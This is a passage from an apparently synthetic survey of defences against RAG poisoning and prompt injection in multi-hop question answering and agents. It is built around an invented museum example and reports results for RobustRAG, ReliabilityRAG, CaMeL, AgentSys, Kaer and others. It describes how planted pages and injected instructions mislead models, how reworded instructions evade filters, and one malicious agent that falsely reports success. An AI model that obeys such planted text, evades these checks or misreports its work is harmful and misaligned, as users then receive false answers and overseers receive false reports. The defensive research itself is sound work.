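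A single attack success rate combines several events that call for different defences. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) records whether the retriever returned the poisoned document separately from whether the answer changed. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) scores each hop separately from the final answer and allows for cases where a hop is wrong and the final answer is still right. A test of a multi-hop system needs both:

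1. Run the system several times without an attack and keep only the questions for which it reliably gets every sub-answer and the final answer right. Zhang and colleagues removed questions to which the system already gave the attacker's answer but kept others that it got wrong. Without an attack, it answered only 82% of their targeted Natural Questions correctly.
2. Ask the model the same questions without any documents, and report separately those it can answer from memory. Garcia recommends a control of this kind, because a model that doesn't need the steps will look as if it had corrected them.
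3. Plant a page that targets one hop and leave the rest of the corpus clean. Repeat this for each hop.
4. For every question, record whether the retriever returned the page, whether the sub-answer changed and whether the final answer changed. Note separately whether the new final answer is the one the attacker wanted.
5. Repeat the test with a harmless page in place of the poisoned one. This would have caught the refusals that counted as successes for Phantom.

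The following numbers are invented. They describe 200 three-hop questions like the one about the Tarnfell Museum, all of which the system answers correctly when there is no attack.

| Poisoned hop | Page retrieved | Sub-answer changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the town) | 160 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 (the river) | 100 | 60 | 51 |
| 3 (the designer) | 60 | 45 | 45 |

Once a sub-answer had changed, the final answer also changed in 75% of cases at the first hop, 85% at the second and 100% at the third. The third figure has to be 100% in this example, because the third sub-answer is also the final answer and no later step can correct it. Poisoning the first hop still changed the most final answers overall, at 30%, compared with about 26% for the second and 23% for the third, but only because the retriever found the first hop's page so often.

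The table also gives a rough value for the repair rate $r$ from the earlier calculation. An error at the first hop must survive two later steps, so $(1-r)^2 = 0.75$ and $r$ is about 0.13. An error at the second hop must survive only one, so $r$ is 0.15. Neither estimate is precise, because there are so few cases. For 60 changed answers out of 80, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 83%.

Some of the 20 final answers that stayed right after an error at the first hop may not be repairs. If Kelby also lay on the Leve, the system would still name Ada Morrow while wrongly placing the museum in Kelby. To tell the difference, a tester has to check whether a later step returned to Ostrey. The same doubt applies to real data, where the Salience Induction attack on GPT-5.1 produced 120 wrong choices but changed only 91 final answers.

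The table leaves out one more case, which needs its own column. In a shared context, the planted page can change the final answer even when the sub-answer stays right.

A tester who wants more cases can skip the planted page and write the false sub-answer directly into the system's record, much as Jia and Mu altered steps. All 200 questions would then begin with an error, instead of 80. If each step has its own context, this closely matches the real attack, because later steps would receive only the word "Kelby" either way. If the steps share a context, it could overstate how often the model recovers, because the planted page supporting Kelby would be missing.

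## Reading passages separately and combining the results

When a model reads all its passages in one prompt, a single planted passage can change how it uses the others, as in the AuthChain attack. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. An attacker who has planted one of ten passages can therefore corrupt only one of the ten answers.

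### Counting keywords

A simple vote would treat "Ostrey" and "the town of Ostrey" as different answers, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead. Suppose the first search in the Tarnfell case returns five passages, one of them planted. The model gets the sub-question "In which town does the Tarnfell Museum stand?" five times, each time with one passage and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.

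| Passage | Answer from this passage alone |
|---|---|
| The museum's own page | Ostrey |
| The planted page | Kelby |
| A regional guidebook | The town of Ostrey |
| An article about a painting on loan | I don't know |
| A bus timetable | Ostrey |

A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts in how many answers each one appears. "Ostrey" gets three, and "Kelby" and "town" get one each. A keyword survives if its count reaches the threshold

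$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta),$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With the usual settings for short answers, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$, the threshold here is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, so only "Ostrey" survives. A last call to the model contains the sub-question and the surviving keyword, but none of the passages, and the model answers "Ostrey".

The method needs several passages that answer the question. If only the museum's page, the guidebook and the planted page had produced answers, the threshold would have been 0.9, and "Kelby" would have stayed in with a count of one. The last call would then have contained the names of both towns. With these settings, a false keyword from a single passage is sure to drop out only if at least four passages give an answer.

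The threshold can also remove the right answer. Xiang and colleagues describe a question about which organisation had suffered a cyberattack on its unclassified websites. One passage pointed to NATO, three others led to different answers, and no keyword reached the threshold. The model guessed "NASA", although it had answered correctly when it read all five passages together.

A second version of RobustRAG combines the passages as the model generates the answer. For each new token, it averages the probabilities that the model assigns after reading each passage alone. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total across passages. If the genuine passages give the first token of "Ostrey" a total of 5.2 and the first token of "Kelby" 0.3, one planted passage can raise the total for "Kelby" to at most 1.3. This version needs access to the model's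 token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### What the certificate covers

For some questions, RobustRAG comes with a certificate, a proof that the answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in up to $k'$ of the $k$ passages that the search returns. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence and places the planted passages at any rank.

The proof starts from the results of a search with no planted passages. Planting $k'$ passages pushes out the $k'$ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top $k-k'$ genuine passages always remain. Some of their keywords have counts high enough to be kept whatever the attacker does, and some have counts too low to be kept even with the attacker's help. The attacker can affect only whether the filter keeps the keywords in between. The certification program tries every combination of these keywords, has the model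 answer from each resulting list, and issues a certificate only if every answer is correct.

The program requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so it can evaluate a defence on a test set but cannot guarantee the answer to a live question. It also requires a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt, which GPT-3.5 did not do.

The 2024 procedure also appears to have a gap. It considers only keywords found in the genuine answers, but if only one or two genuine passages give an answer, the threshold is low enough for the attacker to introduce a new word, as with "Kelby" above. The effect on the published rates is probably small, because a stricter setting ($\alpha = 0.5$), which has this gap only if at most one genuine passage gives an answer, produced nearly the same certified rates.

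With one planted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues certified the following shares of 100 questions from each test set, using keyword counts:

| Model | RealtimeQA (news questions) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 47% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 37% |

For multiple-choice questions, where a plain vote is enough, the rates were 69% to 71%. The defence also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 69% to 59% on RealtimeQA and from 61% to 54% on Natural Questions.

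The certified share of questions falls as more passages are planted. With the stricter setting and Mistral-7B, it was 46% on Natural Questions for one planted passage, 40% for two and 27% for three. With five planted passages out of ten, it was zero because the genuine passages no longer had a majority. PoisonedRAG and KidnapRAG can both plant that many pages, so either attack can exceed the limit.

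A question without a certificate may still get the right answer under attack. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, injected instructions and false claims mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time against RobustRAG. But stronger attacks can succeed on uncertified questions. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a single planted document succeeded against a defence of this design on 43% of questions from Natural Questions, 39% from HotpotQA and 20% from MS-MARCO.

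Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, try to cope with a planted majority by searching again. Their system answers from each document alone, then runs a new search for each candidate answer, leaving out the documents that suggested it. In the Tarnfell case, it would look for further evidence on both Ostrey and Kelby. The method offers no certificate, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the new documents may be poisoned too.

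### Finding the largest consistent set

Reducing each answer to keywords discards most of what the passages contain. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. The model then reads the trusted documents together.

The system first gets an answer from each document alone and drops the documents that led to "I don't know". A small language model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers contradict each other. If the probability is at least 50%, the system records a conflict between the two documents. It then takes the largest set of documents with no conflicts among them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.

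In the example with five passages, the planted page conflicts with the museum's page, the guidebook and the timetable. Those three agree, so they form the largest set. If there were only the museum's page and the planted page, each would be a set of one, and the system would use whichever ranked higher.

Shen and colleagues prove two results about this selection:

- If the comparison model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest consistent set contains exactly the genuine documents.
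- If the comparison model makes mistakes at a limited rate and at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the probability of selecting a malicious one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

The second result gives little information about the exact odds for ten documents, so the paper also uses simulations. In these, the comparison model wrongly reported a conflict between genuine documents 5% of the time and missed 20% or 40% of the real conflicts. Malicious documents rarely got through until they made up about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty.

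This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's in two ways. It covers only which documents the system selects, so a model can still misread genuine ones. It also depends on what the attacker writes, because the proof assumes that the comparison model's mistakes are independent. An answer that names both the right and the wrong town might contradict none of the genuine answers, so all the comparisons would fail together. When Shen and colleagues tried such an attack, the planted document got into the final selection more often, but accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the right answer from the pair.

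In the main tests, one of ten documents contained an injected instruction. These are the shares of Natural Questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly:

| Defence | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG reduced performance very little when there was no attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was larger for short biographies, which are hard to write from a few keywords. On these, it scored 80 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61 for RobustRAG.

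For longer lists of documents, the system draws many small groups, favouring higher-ranked documents, and compares the groups' answers. An attacker therefore benefits from getting a planted document ranked first. With Mistral-7B and 50 documents, a planted document got into the final selection for 61% of RealtimeQA questions when it ranked first, 12% when 25th and under 1% when last.

Shen and colleagues argue that it is hard to reach the top of web search results because search engine companies have fought spam for decades. That argument is weaker when a system searches a private corpus and ranks passages only by similarity to the question, since an attacker can write a page to match a likely sub-question.

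The limits of a half and a fifth also apply only to documents that help answer the question. In the original search results, only 19% to 31% of the documents contained the correct answer, depending on the test set, or about two or three in ten. Two or three planted pages that agree with one another could therefore equal the correct ones in number, and one might be enough if the question is about an obscure museum.

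### Averaging groups of passages

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of passages without first asking the model for answers. In its standard setting, it retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group as a vector and selects the group whose vector is at the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the vectors. It then averages the vectors of the three selected passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and the model answers from that average. For commercial models, which accept only text, Llama-3-8B first turns the average back into words.

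The method relies on clean groups outnumbering the others. With $K$ passages, groups of $n$ and $\varepsilon$ planted passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, which is a majority. With two, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. This limit is well below half of the passages because each planted passage contaminates every group it belongs to.

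Under this condition, Tan and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far an attack can move the selected group's vector, but not that the answer stays correct. The bounds are also wide. For GPT-5-mini on HotpotQA, the average bound under PoisonedRAG was 1.04 radians, or about 60 degrees, and vectors 90 degrees apart have nothing in common. To show that the selected group is clean, Tan and colleagues must also assume that groups with a planted passage lie some distance from the clean ones. A false page about the Tarnfell Museum that closely imitates a genuine page could violate this assumption.

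The measured results are better than the proof would suggest. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage among eight:

| Model and defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, PoisonedRAG | PoisonedRAG succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, none | 55% | 23% | 43% |
| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG | 44% | 31% | 10% |
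| Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG | 50% | 49% | 0% |

PRA-RAG stopped the attack more often than RobustRAG with both models, but with Mistral-7B it answered far fewer questions correctly. With GPT-5-mini and PRA-RAG, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 9% of questions, and 43% of the answers were correct, compared with 49% without an attack. Tan and colleagues did not report results for GPT-5-mini without the defence. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 for RobustRAG. Tan and colleagues designed it to defend against false claims rather than injected instructions.

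Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *RAGSentinel*, measuring how each document changes a separate model's internal state and removing the outliers. Their proof also requires most documents to be genuine and the planted documents to be clearly distant from the genuine ones. They acknowledge that not every false document will meet the second condition.

### Questions that no single passage can answer

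Reading passages separately can backfire if the system hasn't split the question. Suppose it asks the model, for each passage, who designed the bridge over the river that runs through the museum's town. Three genuine pages each supply only one link of the chain, so the model should reply "I don't know" for each of them, but a planted page that states the whole false chain does answer the question.

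RobustRAG would then have only one answer to count, so the threshold would be 0.3 and "Joss Pell" would pass it. ReliabilityRAG would drop the three genuine pages before comparing anything, leaving only the planted page. A model reading all four pages together might at least find Ada Morrow.

PRA-RAG doesn't generate a separate answer from each passage, but it has a similar problem. If a question needs three particular passages out of eight, only one of the 56 groups of three contains them all, and nothing in the selection rule favours that group.

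Results on HotpotQA partly hide this weakness. Vicuna-7B lost 11 points with RobustRAG, but Mistral-7B did slightly better with it than without, likely because some of the questions have shortcuts that let a model answer from one paragraph. Even then, there may be few correct answers to count. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports that for 502 of 700 HotpotQA questions, exactly one of the paragraphs marked as evidence contained the answer.

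Reading each passage separately is much more suitable once the question has been split. The answer to "In which town does the Tarnfell Museum stand?" is one fact that a single page can supply and several pages may repeat. Xiang and colleagues restricted RobustRAG to single-hop questions for this reason, and noted that a system can break a multi-hop question into single-hop ones. They left combining RobustRAG with question splitting for future work.

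### From certified hops to a certified chain

None of these papers works out what certificates for single hops imply for a whole chain, so the following derivation is original and untested.

Let $q_1$ be the first sub-question and $a_1$ its correct answer. A fixed rule inserts $a_1$ into the second sub-question to give $q_2$, and so on up to the last hop. Hop $i$ has a certificate if the system answers $q_i$ correctly no matter what an attacker writes in up to $k'$ of the passages retrieved for $q_i$.

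If every hop has a certificate, the final answer is correct:

1. The first sub-question comes from the user's question, so the planted passages can't affect it. Its certificate guarantees $a_1$, which is Ostrey.
2. The rule therefore produces the right second sub-question, "Which river runs through Ostrey?" The certificate for that hop guarantees the Leve.
3. The third sub-question is then about the bridge over the Leve, and its certificate guarantees Ada Morrow.

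The limit applies to each search separately. If each hop tolerates one planted passage, a three-hop chain tolerates three in total, provided no two are in the same search. The argument also assumes that each hop passes on only its answer, because a planted passage that stayed in the prompt could affect a later hop without counting towards that hop's limit.

If each hop has a certificate with probability $c$, independently of the other hops, the share of fully certified chains with $h$ hops is $c^h$. For $c = 0.7$, that is 49% of chains with two hops, about 34% with three and 24% with four. At the 47% that Xiang and colleagues certified for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, only about 10% of three-hop chains would be fully certified.

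The hops are unlikely to be independent, because an obscure subject probably has few supporting pages at every hop. Certificates would then tend to occur together, and more chains would have all three than the 34% expected under independence. If 70% of sub-answers at each of three hops have certificates, the share of chains with all three can be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how much the certificates overlap.

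Only RobustRAG's certificate fits this argument directly. ReliabilityRAG guarantees, with some probability, that the selected documents are genuine, so a guarantee for the whole chain also requires the model to read them correctly at every hop. PRA-RAG's bound can't guarantee even the first sub-answer, since a small movement of the vector might be enough to turn "Ostrey" into "Kelby".

The argument for RobustRAG also has a gap, because its certificate guarantees a correct answer but not a particular wording. Xiang and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer, so "Ostrey", "Ostrey, a town near Kelby" and even "Ostrey or Kelby" would all pass. An attacker who controls the in-between keywords may be able to choose among such responses. If the system puts "Ostrey, a town near Kelby" into the next sub-question, the search may return different passages, including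 one about the river through Kelby. The second hop's certificate covers only the search for "Which river runs through Ostrey?", so the proof fails at this step even though the first sub-answer was correct.

To close the gap, a system can put each sub-answer into a standard form before it writes the next sub-question. For a town, this could be one entry from a fixed list of places, with an identifier in case two towns share a name. If $R_i$ is the set of all responses that an attacker could cause at hop $i$, and $N$ is the program that converts a response to its standard form, the chain needs

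$$N(r) = a_i \quad \text{for every } r \in R_i.$$

The program must not read the retrieved passages, or the attacker could influence the conversion. It should also reject an answer such as "Ostrey or Kelby" instead of picking a town. Rejection keeps the wrong town out of the next search, but the user gets no answer. A hop where an attacker can force a rejection therefore doesn't qualify for a certificate.

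Without a standard form for sub-answers, a tester would have to certify the next hop for every possible wording. If each sub-answer could be worded three ways, there would be three versions of the second sub-question and up to nine of the third.

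## Keeping the steps apart from one another

Putting each sub-answer into a standard form closes the gap in the certificates and also limits what a poisoned document can pass to the next step. Several system designs build on this idea, but researchers developed most of them for agents that send email, move money or edit files, where the danger is an unauthorised action rather than a false answer.

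### Passing on only a typed sub-answer

In the simplest design, the system answers each sub-question in a fresh prompt and passes on only a typed sub-answer, which has a fixed form such as a date, a number or one entry from a list. An ordinary program checks its form, inserts the value into the next sub-question and discards everything else, including the retrieved passages.

Suppose the attacker, as in KidnapRAG, has planted a bait page about the Tarnfell Museum that contains an instruction to research an invented subject. The model answering the first sub-question may follow the instruction and return the subject's name. The program rejects this answer because the name isn't in its list of towns. The system can then try other passages or tell the user it has no answer, but neither the instruction nor the invented subject reaches the next search.

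If the page instead states that the museum is in Kelby, the program finds Kelby in the list and accepts it, so the final answer is still Joss Pell.

An injected instruction can do little more than determine which of the permitted values is returned. If there are $n$ permitted values, one sub-answer conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits. For a list of 2,000 towns, that is about 11 bits, or less than two characters of ordinary text.

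*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that shop online, schedule meetings and fix software bugs. One model reads the untrusted text and passes on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The design also caps the number of values, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. No injected instruction succeeded against the three defended agents. The paper does not try to defend against false or misleading information.

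Their shopping agent does get some protection against false claims. The reading model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the acting model receives only the medians, so one dishonest review has little influence among many honest ones. Town names have no median, but a vote over separate passages, as in RobustRAG, could provide similar protection.

Names are harder to restrict than numbers. It is easy to find a list of towns, but not one of everyone who might have designed a bridge. A field that accepts any name also accepts instructions, although a limit of a few words would exclude most of them. The operator could build a list from page titles in the corpus, but an attacker who can publish pages could then add entries to it, including KidnapRAG's invented subject. A list from a source the attacker can't edit avoids this problem, but it may lack the new or obscure names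 that people use retrieval to find.

Separate contexts may also reduce accuracy, as they did by about four points in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' test. That test used free-text sub-answers, so restricting sub-answers to a strict type could reduce accuracy more.

### One model that reads and one that acts

Many later designs start from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which aimed to let an assistant safely read email and act on it. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes requests between them. It stores the quarantined model's output under a variable name, and the privileged model sees only that name.

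For the Tarnfell question, the privileged model would request a search about the museum and have the quarantined model find the town in the results. The privileged model would then request a search for the river through that town without seeing the town's name. A planted page can't change this sequence, but it can still put "Kelby" into the variable.

The variable could also contain an injected instruction. The controller would insert it into the quarantined model's next prompt, and that model might follow it when naming the river. Willison warns against chaining models in this way. In an email assistant, the quarantined model can't send anything even if it follows the instruction, but in question answering its output becomes the answer. Willison allows the privileged model to see an output if a program has verified that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. The same check on every value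 that passes between hops would also keep instructions out of the quarantined model's later prompts.

Willison did not test the design, and he called it "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and unpleasant to use. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) later tested a similar split between a reading agent without email tools and an acting agent that receives structured fields. The test used 649 injected instructions that had all worked on a single agent. Withholding the email tool from the reading agent left two successful attacks, and adding the structured fields left none. When the structure was validated without splitting the agent, attacks still succeeded 4% and 14% of the time in two email tasks.

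The first of these results is of little use to a question-answering operator, who has no dangerous tool to withhold. *DRIFT* (2025) gives an example of the remaining risk. In a travel task, an agent with limits on its actions and data still copied planted text from hotel reviews into its final answer. The text had arrived with the first tool result and was still in the prompt after a later booking step.

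### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a fixed plan and a record of sources to the two-model design, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads any document. An invented plan of this kind for the Tarnfell question might be:

```
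pages1 = search("Tarnfell Museum location")
town   = read("In which town does the museum stand?", pages1)
pages2 = search("river through " + town)
river  = read("Which river runs through " + town + "?", pages2)
pages3 = search("designer of the bridge over the " + river)
answer = read("Who designed the bridge?", pages3)
```

Each `read` is a call to the quarantined model. Planted text can change the value of `town`, but it can't add, remove or reorder the lines.

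The software that runs the plan also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or blocks the call. For example, one CaMeL policy blocks a payment unless the recipient's name came from the user.

A policy of this kind can miss a false value. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, imagine a user who asks an agent to repay Joe for a bouquet from a particular shop. The recipient comes from the user, so the policy allows the payment. But the agent has to look up the price, and a planted page could list an inflated one, causing the agent to pay Joe too much.

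The problem is worse in multi-hop question answering, where every sub-answer comes from a retrieved document. Blocking searches that contain untrusted values would stop the Tarnfell question after the first hop, but allowing them would let "Kelby" through, since "Ostrey" and "Kelby" would have the same kind of record. The records could still help after an attack if they name individual documents. An operator who discovers the planted page could then find every answer that depended on it, which is impossible with DeFT-RAG's cache.

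Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a program that checks the plan before it runs. One of their rules forbids disconnecting a computer from a network until the plan has reached a confirmation step. An operator could similarly require every plan to check a sub-answer before using it in a search. The program can prove that the plan includes the check, but not that the check would catch Kelby.

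### AgentSys and its separate workers

In AgentSys, from Wen and colleagues, the main agent chooses each step as it goes. Before a tool call, it declares which fields it needs, such as a town's name. A temporary worker agent with its own context then receives the tool's output, the requested fields and a short list of earlier calls, but not the user's question. The worker returns the fields, and the system discards the rest.

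Before a worker can use a tool that could change something, such as one for sending email, a separate validator model compares the call with the user's request. The validator has no access to the retrieved text. If it rejects the call, another model deletes from the retrieved text anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks involving banking, travel, Slack and office work. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

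| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentSys, separate workers only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys, no separate workers | 62.5% | 50.2% | 8.6% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. AgentSys kept almost all of the security without that loss. The full test took 0.8 million tokens without a defence, 3.3 million with AgentSys and 6.1 million with CaMeL. The CaMeL figures come from a paper presenting a competing system, and the tests used a small model that may have struggled to write complete programs.

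The row for separate workers alone is the closest to question answering, because the validator checks only calls that could change something, and a search only reads. In a system that only searches, neither the validator nor the step that deletes instructions would ever run.

Wen and colleagues also measured when planted text does the most damage to an undefended agent. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time if the text arrived with the first result, 15% with the second, 6% with the third and never with the fourth. They say earlier text succeeds more often because it stays in the prompt for every later decision. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since the researchers did not test the same text at different positions within one task.

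The main weakness of AgentSys is the form of the returned values, which the final check requires only to be valid JSON, a common data format. A text field for a town's name could therefore contain an instruction, and the worker could add a field that the main agent never requested. When Wen and colleagues tried an adaptive attack through this channel, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. When another model repeatedly refined the planted text, the rate reached 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. Rejecting undeclared fields would be an easy improvement. Replacing text fields with stricter types would protect more but bring back the problem of unlisted names.

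### Four defences for six agents

Some systems divide the work among several permanent agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built one with six agents to analyse financial documents: a coordinator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tested 14 kinds of injection with 50 texts each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its role. For each kind, they reported the highest success rate among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

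Four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%:

- Each message between agents has a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin.
- A filter at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and looks for instructions.
- Each agent can use only the tools its role requires.
- A monitor looks for unusual patterns of messages.

The filter matters most for poisoned documents. For injections in retrieved text and other tool results, the filter alone reduced the attack success rate from 43% to 9.5%, while signatures made no difference. A signature proves only which agent sent a message, so if the retrieval agent accepts the planted page, it will sign "Kelby" like any other answer.

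Signatures reduced injections passed between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but this result is hard to explain. A signature should stop an outsider from forging a message, but a genuine agent should still be able to sign and send an instruction it picked up from a document. Paul and Nandy's attacks include messages from compromised agents.

The total also doesn't match the results for the separate categories of attack. With all four defences, attacks in the four categories succeeded 3.8%, 4.6%, 1.2% and 3.4% of the time. Weighting these rates by the number of attacks in each category gives about 3.2%, while the same method reproduces the undefended rate of 31.2% exactly. The difference is too small to change the conclusion. It is a more serious limitation that the attack texts were fixed before the defences were added, and Paul and Nandy warn that an adaptive attacker might do better. They also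 don't report how many ordinary tasks the defended system completed, but the instruction filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages.

### When the right next question depends on the last answer

The main objection to fixed plans is that a system often can't know its later steps in advance. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent fixing failing software tests. Its next step depends on the error message, and each repair may reveal another error. Adding branches to the plan helps only with problems someone has foreseen, and an attacker who controls the text used to select a branch can choose which one the system takes.

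Not every multi-hop question needs this flexibility. The plan for the Tarnfell question has blanks, but its three steps are the same whatever the town is called. *ROPE* (2026) similarly sorts 57 AgentDojo tasks into 25 that are fully specified, 26 that leave some values open and only 6 that leave the actions open. A fixed plan can use a variable for an open value. It fails if, for example, the system has to ask which of two rivers in Ostrey the user means, or if the museum has moved and the question refers to its old site.

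Xiang and colleagues also count only 6 tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that need a new plan or policy, so the benchmark greatly understates how much a fixed plan limits an agent. A lack of replanning also can't explain most of CaMeL's losses in Wen and colleagues' test, where its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Failing all six tasks would account for only about 6 of those points.

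One reply is to allow replanning but restrict the information that can trigger it. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent report a failure only by choosing from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "access denied". The planner receives the reported failure, the user's task and the current plan, but no text from the agent. It can then repeat a step, change its instructions, assign it to another agent, add steps, or remove unfinished ones. A program rejects any new plan that breaks the original security rules.

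They tested Kaer on 14 simulated tasks, each with an obstacle that the original request did not mention. In the attacks, one of the system's own agents was malicious, which gives the attacker more control than a planted document would. The first number in each cell is the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the second is the share of attacks blocked:

| System | gpt-5.6-sol | gpt-5.6-terra | deepseek-v4-pro |
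|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (Magentic-One) | 91% / 35% | 79% / 48% | 84% / 50% |
| Rules fixed in advance (ControlValve) | 54% / 70% | 34% / 80% | 54% / 79% |
| Kaer, free-text failure reports | 74% / 76% | 60% / 76% | 51% / 72% |
| Kaer, fixed failure list | 64% / 92% | 66% / 88% | 41% / 80% |

With the two GPT models, Kaer completed more tasks than ControlValve and blocked more attacks, so restricted replanning worked better than rules fixed in advance. With deepseek-v4-pro, Kaer was hardly more secure than ControlValve and completed fewer tasks. Replacing free-text reports with the fixed list consistently improved security, but its effect on completed tasks varied. Each completion rate is based on only 70 runs.

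Most of the tasks that Kaer could not complete required the planner to have information an agent had found, such as a file's location. In question answering, a bridge entity is this kind of information. But the planner doesn't always need it, because a program can insert a bridge entity such as "Ostrey" into the next step while the planner receives only confirmation that the first step succeeded.

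The failure list also lets an agent at a later step question an earlier answer, which agents with separate contexts normally cannot do. One permitted report is that an earlier value contradicts evidence the agent has verified. If the search for the river returned a genuine page placing the museum in Ostrey, the agent could report the contradiction without passing on any text from the page. The planner could then have the system look up the town again. An attacker could trigger the same report to waste searches, but Kaer limits the number of repairs.

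However, Kaer does not replan if nobody notices a problem. Its weakest result with gpt-5.6-sol was against an agent that skipped its work and reported success, an attack that succeeded 34% of the time. The undefended system caught every such case because its coordinator read the agents' replies. A false sub-answer that looks successful, like "Kelby", would also get past Kaer, and Mallick and colleagues explicitly exclude answer correctness from its guarantees.

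Another defence keeps the step-by-step agent but limits the form of the answers it can get about untrusted text. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, hide reviews, comments and similar parts of a web page behind placeholders. The agent can ask a second model about the hidden text, but must first choose the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or one of several options it lists itself. In 100 tasks on purpose-built websites, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as without the defence, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the attacks in a separate test succeeded.

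This would be harder with the Tarnfell question, because an agent that has never heard of Ostrey can't list it as an option. Some tasks on a version of the software site GitLab also needed free text, which Nikolić and colleagues let the agent receive if the user approved. A user would probably spot an instruction in a field meant for a town, but someone who doesn't know where the museum is can't judge whether "Kelby" is right. The method also relies on the trusted parts of a website, and a page written entirely by an attacker has none.

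In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, a planner that has not read the bug report writes three possible plans, and a model that has read it returns only the number of the best one. A question-answering system could adapt in the same way by writing several possible next sub-questions and having the reading model pick one. Planted text could influence the choice but couldn't add a new question. The method fails if the right sub-question isn't among the options, which is likely when the documents contain something unexpected. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that a restricted hand-off still has to compress everything the reading model has seen.

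### Tests on multi-hop questions

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from tool use. The tests of CaMeL, AgentSys and Kaer used simulated office, banking or programming tasks. Jacob and colleagues used shopping, scheduling and bug fixing, and Nikolić and colleagues used websites. Paul and Nandy's system retrieved documents, but they measured whether agents exceeded their roles. Kang and Li tested DeFT-RAG, which has nearly separate contexts, on multi-hop questions but without an attacker.

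Unlike the other defences in this section, *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the steps connected and filters the text passed between them. It compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases, blocks text that is too similar and shortens text that is somewhat similar. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues tested it by attacking a system of cooperating models on 30 HotpotQA questions. The filter blocked all 30 instructions inserted into tool results with each of five models.

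Even without the defence, though, the models followed almost none of these instructions. Four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed none, and Qwen3-4B followed two. Instructions reworded to avoid the list still succeeded 57% to 67% of the time with the defence in place, almost as often as without it.

An attack counted as successful only if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. The results therefore don't measure how often a false sub-answer passes from one hop to the next.

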